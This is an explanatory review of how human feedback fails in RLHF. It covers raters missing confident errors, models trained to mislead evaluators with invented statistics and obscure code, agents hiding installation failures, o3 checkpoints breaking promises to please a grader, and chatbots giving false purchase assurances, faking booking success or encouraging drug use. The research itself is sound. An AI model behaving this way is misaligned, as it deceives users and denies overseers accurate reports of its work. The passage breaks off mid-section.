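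The questionnaire asked directly about endorsement, but a majority of these raters spotted it in only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained experts both identified. They also rated the friend and therapist responses almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. The sample of 30 is small, and the experts agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. Endorsement can also be the right response if someone really has treated the writer badly, and outsiders who have read only one side of a quarrel cannot easily judge that.

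Chi and colleagues didn't ask the people who had written the posts to rate the responses, so the study can't show whether outsiders do better than users. Outsiders might do better if the writers would have missed more than 12 of the 30. To find out, researchers would need to show the same two responses, one honest and one flattering, to the person who wrote the prompt and to several outsiders. They would also need prompts with a known right answer, such as a business plan with an arithmetic error. Otherwise, they couldn't tell an outsider who resists flattery from one who doesn't understand what the user needs.

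## When raters cannot check whether the answer is right

A rater can know exactly what the user wants and still be unable to tell whether a response provides it. In its 2017 account of learning from comparisons, OpenAI described training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object while people judged its attempts on video. The policy learned to block the camera's view of the object with the hand, which looked to them like a successful grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

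A hand in front of the object looked much like a hand holding it, so the raters' choices did little to train the reward model to score the two differently. The policy could therefore learn to put the hand in front of the object without any plan to deceive people. An error lowers the score only if a rater notices it, so training can raise the score either by reducing errors or by producing errors that raters miss. The result depends partly on which is easier to learn.

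Citations are a clear example in text. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that raters can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced if they check the citations, which takes a lot of work and which they skip during preference collection. Raters may also reward whatever is quickest to verify. Ziegler and colleagues suspected this when their summarizer learned to copy from the source text.

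### How confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo measured how many factual errors paid raters miss. Language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, with hidden instructions that made some responses cautious and others authoritative. Raters marked the errors in each response and were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The table shows how often the raters and the researchers found a factual error, excluding refusals.

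| Style of answer | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and less than a tenth of those in assertive ones, even if every error they marked was real. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance, but the gap between raters and researchers on assertive answers is too large for that. The researchers also weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis.

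The raters could look things up, but the pay gave them little reason to spend long on it. They received 60 pence to check a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. At the reported median of over £13 an hour, that implies less than three minutes per pair.

A separate group scored the answers' overall quality, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Good answers may sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't prove that tone raised the scores. In an earlier part of the study, though, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did. *Style Over Substance* (2023) similarly reports that judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were short or ungrammatical.

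### Training on judgments that miss errors

If raters miss certain errors, training might make those errors more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests, about 34 per problem.

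For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of arguments for particular answers and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The substitute reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

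New raters then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people hired on Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading comprehension question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
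|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The rises of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted wrong outputs 50–60% more often after the model was trained. This comparison used only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Across all problems, approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely improved. After the model was trained on task-specific judgments, raters misjudged 58.5% of its reading answers, more than they would have by guessing at random.

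The trained models defended wrong answers more skillfully. When asked about funding for open-access journals, the original reading model argued vaguely that publishers would have more money to invest. The trained model supported the same wrong answer with invented statistics, which convinced a rater. One trained model's program passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

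Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), and the error rate rose for most individual raters in every setup. When the researchers used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

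### How much the setup caused

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code from Wen and colleagues' study and disputed their description of the setup as ordinary RLHF. In the reading task, the code cut off each passage after 482 tokens. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to choose the right answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage. The policy could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't have recognized a correct answer, so persuasion was almost the only way to raise the score.

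Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, used the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy remained near chance, so the full passages seem to account for most of the gain.

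Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was intrinsic to the design, because real raters can't check everything either. This is a reasonable defense of using a reward model without access to the passage, but a weaker defense of using a policy without access to it, since developers would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. The paper didn't mention that either model lacked the passage. The reading results are best understood as evidence of what can happen when the model can't find the answer and the judge can't check it, and they don't show how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

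The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. If people accepted 70% of wrong answers, as in the original study, they would accept a wrong answer to about 20% of questions when 28% of answers are wrong, compared with 35% when half are wrong. Better accuracy would then reduce the harm even if each error were just as persuasive.

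The programming result has held up somewhat better. The experiment's code truncated roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, and nobody has rerun this part with the limits removed. The result's main weakness is that the reward came from two tests per problem instead of a model trained on human choices.

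### When raters see only part of what happened

The raters in these studies could at least read the whole response. An AI agent that installs software or searches the web also does work that the rater never sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this situation mathematically. They compare the true value of what the agent did with the value a rater would expect after seeing only part of it, and define two failures relative to the policy that is actually best:

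- Deceptive inflation: the trained policy looks better to raters and causes them to overestimate its results more.
- Overjustification: the trained policy causes raters to underestimate its results less, but achieves worse results.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, but a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The agent can hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which carries a further penalty, set here at 1 point. The rater sees only a log. If the log shows only that the drivers were installed, the agent may have stopped there (1 point) or tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure (1 − 5 − 1 = −5 points).

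Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that the rater considers the two explanations for a silent log equally likely. The rater then values a silent log at

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$$

A failure reported openly is worth −4, so hiding the failure looks better to the rater even though it is worse. The first two columns of figures in the table show the average results. The last two apply if CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure.

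| What the agent does | True value, 50% case | Value to rater, 50% case | True value, 10% case | Value to rater, 10% case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the 50% case, training favors hiding errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. Reporting them would look better to the rater only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a log showing no errors meant a hidden failure.

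In the 10% case, the rater is suspicious enough to stop the agent from hiding errors, but also suspects an agent that sensibly stops after installing the drivers. Training therefore favors overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that usually fails so that the log will show it hid nothing.

Lang and colleagues prove that when none of the policies that look best to raters is truly best, training selects a policy with at least one of these failures. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It also assumes that the rater weighs every possible explanation, averages their values and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. They consider this optimistic, since real people would probably do worse. However, the proof also keeps raters' beliefs fixed, whereas people who judge several batches might learn that silent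 logs are suspicious. The theorem establishes the kind of failure but not how large or common it is.

### Models that follow the grader

In this theory, the agent doesn't need to know that a rater exists, because training reinforces whatever looks good. A model could also learn to predict what its grader rewards and act on that prediction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

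They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. For a late version, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In separate coding tests about style, later versions also tended to side more with the grader over users or OpenAI's leaders.

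This adds a reason to worry about unchecked answers. If a model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards, good behavior under careful checking is weak evidence about how it will behave elsewhere. But the study gives little direct evidence about whether models trained on human choices form similar beliefs about raters. The grader in the documents was an automated program that scored code, and the training run didn't use human comparisons. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

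### Helping raters check answers

More time should help with some tasks. People with no time limit established the right answers for the reading task, while raters with three minutes accepted 41–47% of wrong answers even before RLHF. But Wen and colleagues didn't give comparable raters different amounts of time, so we don't know how much an extra ten minutes would help. The programming raters put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs but still made more mistakes.

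Specialists may find errors that other raters miss, and Hosking and colleagues suggest using a pool of trained raters with a financial incentive to be accurate. When they checked ordinary answers themselves, they found about five times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did, but they may also have spent longer checking, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Wen and colleagues trained their raters, dropped the weakest and paid more for correct judgments, but the remaining raters still accepted many wrong answers. Even experts cannot find every error before someone acts on the answer.

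Tools help raters most when they run tests the policy hasn't already learned to pass. Wen and colleagues let raters run programs, but the model had learned from simple tests like the ones raters tended to write. A tool that generated unusual inputs might have exposed more errors. Better access to source material can matter even more. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, restoring the full passages raised accuracy from near chance to 72%. This is the most direct measurement here of how much better information helps, but the judge was a reward model rather than a human, and the policy received the passages too.

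An AI-written critique could point to the line of a program that fails, so that a rater only has to check that line instead of searching the whole program. However, Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such help, including critiques and debates between models, hadn't tested it on errors that mislead people. A useful test would start with wrong answers that unaided raters accept and measure how many they reject after reading a critique. It would also count the right answers that critiques lead raters to reject, because a critic trained to win raters' approval could learn to make convincing but false objections.

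Developers can also check a sample of the work fully. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing expensive judgments based on everything that happened with cheaper ones based on part of it. In the 50% case above, a hidden failure is worth −5 to a rater who sees everything and −2 to one who sees only the log. If the reward model roughly averages these values, raters would have to fully inspect more than two-thirds of hidden failures before an openly reported error, worth −4, scored better than a hidden one.

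If raters instead took off 3 points for hiding a failure, the two values would be −7 and −3, and inspecting just over a quarter would be enough. But the heavier penalty would also make an unexplained silence look worse when the agent had sensibly stopped after the drivers. Developers who punish concealment more in order to reduce inspections could therefore get agents that do unnecessary work to show they aren't hiding a failure.

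## When raters never see what the answer leads to

A rater who can inspect everything an AI agent has done may still not know what the results will be. This matters most for advice, whose value depends entirely on what someone does after reading it. The user may ignore a wrong answer and come to no harm, or misunderstand a correct one and end up worse off.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios, named conditions that might be responsible, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. When the researchers gave three language models the full scenarios, the answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. A control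 group, who mostly used internet search or their own knowledge, did better. The models included GPT-4o and were old by 2026, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

Part of the problem was that users left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. A rater could have correctly marked such a response as accurate without knowing that the user would disregard it.

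### How a response can distort the rater's forecast

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that RLHF can make advice worse because raters judge it before seeing its results. This immediate feedback depends partly on the rater's forecast of what will happen if the user follows the advice, and the rater often bases that forecast mainly on the response itself. Training therefore rewards a chatbot both for giving advice that leads to better results and for making raters expect better results than the advice will bring.

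Hindsight feedback is a judgment made after the rater has seen a real or simulated result. Liang and colleagues define a value for each kind of feedback. In simplified form, suppose a user reads response $y$ and then takes action $a$. The result depends on facts $s$ that the user doesn't know for certain, and $U(s,a)$ is how good the result is for the user. The foresight value is

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(y) = \sum_s b(s \mid y)\,U(s,a)$$

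where $b(s \mid y)$ is how likely the rater thinks each possibility is after reading the response. The hindsight value is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(y) = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s,a)$$

where $p(s)$ comes from a separate model that predicts outcomes without seeing the response. (The full definitions also add up results over time and give later ones less weight.)

The response affects the user's action in both formulas. In the first, it also affects what the rater believes the action will achieve, so false optimism raises the value. In the second, the chatbot can raise the value only by leading the user to an action that the separate model predicts will turn out better.

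### A television without the required feature

Liang and colleagues' main example is an online shop where a chatbot advises customers. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the feature they need gets −1. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first gives a utility of 1 and buying the second gives 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

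Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. One chatbot falsely says that two of them do. Another says that none do, so the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If the customer is 90% sure that the false assurance is true and plans to buy the cheaper of the two, its foresight value is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

With these values as scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 69% chance that the customer prefers the false assurance if asked at once. After the television arrives, the false assurance has a value of −1 and the honest answer 0, so the customer would prefer the false assurance only 27% of the time.

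A chatbot trained on the immediate choices should therefore learn to give the false assurance, however many of them the developer collects.

### Training on simulated outcomes

To test this, Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from Meta, as chatbots that give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customers, who each chose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, but the customer had to ask about the features. The larger model also compared the service from two chatbots, providing 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

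The simulated customer chose between the chatbots either before learning whether the option it had picked met its requirement (immediate feedback) or afterward (hindsight feedback). The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
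| Reinforcement learning | Outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | Outcomes simulated by the 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, ratings rose but utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. Before they found out, they were almost perfectly satisfied. The same pattern appeared with restaurant and course advice.

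Training on shopping also affected honesty on other tasks. Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of tests for made-up information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training on simulated outcomes.

These results depend on an AI model reacting as customers would. The researchers checked this on ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and the AI model's preferred chatbot matched the majority's every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. A model that agreed with the majority in only 75% of scenarios would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

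The experiment also doesn't show whether raters erred because they predicted the outcome badly or because they lacked a fact. The television's lack of 8K resolution could be checked before the purchase, so a rater who could see the product table would have caught the lie immediately. Simulated outcomes should matter more when nobody can look up the answer, such as whether someone will be happier after changing careers, but those outcomes are also much harder to simulate.

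### Testing the trained chatbots on people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with a version of Llama-3-8B trained on one kind of feedback or the other. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, the researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to keep the product or return it.

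| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were nearly identical even though one chatbot's advice was far worse, which is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss harmful advice. The worse chatbot led by only 0.05 points, well within the margin of error of about 0.3, so the ratings are weaker evidence that people reward false assurances, as the simulated customers apparently did.

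The participants finished in about five minutes and weren't spending their own money. Real buyers might check the product page before paying for a television, which would reduce the harm.

### How accurate the simulator has to be

Liang and colleagues claim that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting the simulator's predictions. The results support this. The 7B model simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70B model, but utility was still positive, at 0.12 compared with 0.18.

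However, this was an easy test because the simulator mainly had to report whether a product had a feature, which the product table usually stated. A chatbot can also be rewarded for a simulator's errors without causing them. If the simulator always wrongly predicts that a certain supplement is harmless, the chatbot can learn to recommend it, just as it can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

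The simulator also has to predict what people will do with the advice. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated. A developer using such simulations would probably underestimate how often people misunderstand a response, and so reward clear explanations too little.

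Even an accurate simulation of an outcome may not reveal that a better option was available. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained on simulated outcomes said only the $950 one was suitable. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. The racks would adjust as promised, so using the dishwasher would give the customer no reason to suspect they had overpaid by $180. The researchers also tested a version in which the simulated customer received full information after deciding, but real buyers seldom get that.

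Slow consequences are harder still. Liang and colleagues prove that if a simulation stops after $N$ steps, the difference in value that it shows between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible results of a single step, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The error shrinks as the simulation gets longer, but how quickly depends on $\gamma$. If each step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a 30-day simulation misses at most 4% of the largest possible difference. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, it can miss 73%. A month may be long enough to judge a television but not a decision to leave a job.

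Rare harms create a different problem. If each rater sees one accurately simulated outcome of advice with a rare but serious risk, nearly all of them will see it turn out well. Their comparisons will favor the advice whether the harm is mild or severe, as in the earlier case of 90 users who gained slightly and 10 who lost a lot. Raters would have to see the range of possible outcomes, or give each one a numerical score, for their feedback to properly reflect the severity of the rare harm.

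### Preferences and measured performance

Programming allows a direct test of whether people prefer the tools that help them most, because researchers can time the work. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve short coding problems. Some worked without AI, some with a chat assistant and some with a tool that suggested code as they typed.

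The clearest mismatch between programmers' preferences and their speed involved two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama model. With autocomplete and chat results combined, people using the larger model took 64 seconds less per task than people without AI, who averaged 400 seconds. Those using the smaller model took 10 seconds longer than people without AI. Yet programmers accepted only 5% of the larger model's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's, and rated the larger model less helpful (3.3 out of 10 against 4.2). They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow.

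Neither the 64-second saving nor the gap in acceptance was statistically significant, so this comparison is only suggestive. Participants did rate chat as significantly more helpful than typed suggestions, although they performed similarly with both.

Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from the larger CodeLlama model survived more often than code from the smaller one, which fits the timing results better than the acceptance rates do. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it formatted, then delete it. Checking what survives is a simple form of hindsight feedback, though a minute is too short to reveal most bugs.

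Studies of teaching have found similar mismatches. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026), one AI tutor asked students reflective questions about programming and another helped them improve their prompts to a chatbot. The questioning tutor had better effects, but students thought they learned more from the prompt tutor. In one session, they copied 17 of the prompt tutor's 35 suggested prompts unchanged. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) reports that students learned equally well from AI and educator feedback but found the AI feedback more motivating. A developer who trained a tutor on student ratings could therefore make it more popular without improving its teaching.

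Developers could measure learning directly instead. *StudentBench* (2026) scored AI tutors by how much students improved on sections of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Across 2,383 participants, AI and human tutoring produced statistically equivalent gains. Measuring learning avoids the problem with ratings but gives much less detailed feedback. One student's improvement depends on the whole tutoring session and on their effort and luck that day, so it can't show which of two replies was better.

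### When people misjudge results they have seen

Hindsight feedback assumes that people can recognize a bad result once it has happened. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that experienced programmers sometimes can't. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% reduction, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

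These developers had done the work themselves but had never seen how long the same task would have taken without AI. The dishwasher customer also saw only one outcome. Simulated hindsight could in principle show both outcomes, which real experience can't.

The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026), the research organization that ran the trial, concluded in an update that developers were probably faster with the AI tools of early 2026 than with those of a year earlier. Its new data gave only weak evidence of how much faster, partly because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The finding that people can misjudge their own speed doesn't depend on the tools they used.

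People may also act on a false belief without discovering that it is false. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message, but above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed. Some of these users with false beliefs had ended relationships or lost money because of them, and most still held those beliefs.

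The ratings in the first group are low partly because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret. The high ratings in the second group are more informative. Asking those users again a month later probably wouldn't have produced much better labels, because experience hadn't corrected the belief that shaped their judgment.

In other cases, the problems fall on someone other than the person giving feedback. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers who had used AI felt more productive. Other developers then extended the code without AI and without knowing who had written it. The most likely effect was a modest disadvantage for those who inherited AI-assisted code, though the estimate was very uncertain. Personal advice can affect other people too. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites experiments in which flattering advice from AI changed how people felt about their relationships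 with others. A partner or colleague might judge that advice differently from the user, but normally nobody asks them to rate it.

### Guessing what an agent will be able to do

Raters of an AI agent also have to predict whether the agent can handle what comes after a risky move, because the move's value depends on it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a rater who prefers it may train a less capable car to take that road and fall off the cliff.

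The test used a small grid world with a goal and two cliff squares, and a program acted as the rater. The agent took random steps a fixed share of the time, and the program chose between routes using an assumed value for that share. The table shows the trained agent's average reward.

| Random steps the rater assumed | Agent with no random steps | Agent with 10% random steps | Agent with 30% random steps | Agent with 50% random steps |
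|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when the rater accurately assumed how often they would take random steps. The exception was the agent with 10% random steps, which did better when the rater assumed it would take none. For the two agents with the most random steps, an accurate assumption improved on assuming none by only about 0.4 and 1.1 points. The largest losses came when the rater assumed that the agent with no random steps would take some.

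Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs influence real people. Before comparing videos of a simulated self-driving car, some participants watched it drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither. Each comparison paired faster driving with more cautious driving, and both were legal. People who had seen the crashes leaned more toward caution than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

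The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. The researchers analyzed only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers in which participants were extremely confident, so the effect on ordinary labels could be different.

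To avoid this kind of forecast, researchers in the 2017 Atari experiments instructed raters to judge only what happened in the clip. That works when a clip shows the result, but a rater judging the first steps of a long programming task has to guess whether the agent can finish it. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the agent's known limits and regularly showing them its latest behavior during collection.

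Showing raters the agent's recent behavior has a drawback, because the relevant ability is the one the agent will have after training. A rater who has just watched it fail may reject an ambitious approach that it will soon be able to carry out. In the grid world, the agent that never slipped earned 7.92 when the rater expected it never to slip, but less than half that when the rater expected it to slip 10% of the time.

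## Collecting feedback from people who use the model

Judgments from people who use a model could supply much of what raters outside deployment miss, but how much depends on which user reactions the developer records.

| Signal | Does the person know the context? | Can they check the answer? | Have they seen the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Yes | Only with enough skill and time | Usually not |
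| Choice between two responses | Yes, if the request is a real one | Only with enough skill and time, though a difference between the responses may expose an error | Usually not |
| Follow-up message | Yes | Often in part, for example by running the code | Sometimes |
| Edits to the output | Yes | Often, because they are working with it | Some of it |
| Continued use | Yes | Only with enough skill and time | Some results, but from many responses at once |

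### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot react to about 0.1% of messages with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million responses, a tenth of which had received a heart. Users had seen only one response each time, so there were no pairs to compare, and the reward model predicted the chance that a response would get a heart. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts those versions had received.

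The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving hearts a different weight in each. All three also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, which Meta had trained on hired raters' judgments. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
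| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to someone who was still typing. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, since a question keeps the conversation going. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

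The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. It is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 9.7% increase is less certain than it looks. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions but calculated the margin of error as if every prompt came from a different person, so a few enthusiastic users could account for much of the difference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

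OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, which seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says user feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

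OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, although none measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of users' positive signals. It later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

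The thumbs data may not have been the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and named other changes in the same update, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and each may have contributed once they were combined. OpenAI didn't publish a test that removed one change at a time. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs and that GPT-4o then overoptimized it, because reinforcement learning raises whichever reward is easiest to raise. That would fit Meta's experience with hearts, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a reward model.

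The episode is stronger evidence about the A/B test. Suppose someone drafts an angry message to a colleague and ChatGPT praises it. The user knows the history of the quarrel but may click thumbs-up before sending the message and seeing how the colleague reacts. Training on thumbs ratings rewards the praise, and an A/B test that counts those ratings records it as a success. The evaluation then has the same flaw as the training labels, as in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project.

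Sharma and colleagues flagged conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. In some, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send almost unchanged. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these effects received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

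### Learning which users to manipulate

A chatbot trained on user feedback can learn to predict, from cues in the conversation, which users will reward bad behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations that another language model, playing the user, had marked as especially good or bad.

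In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot had started with safety training and almost never encouraged them at first, but it learned to do so within a few rounds.

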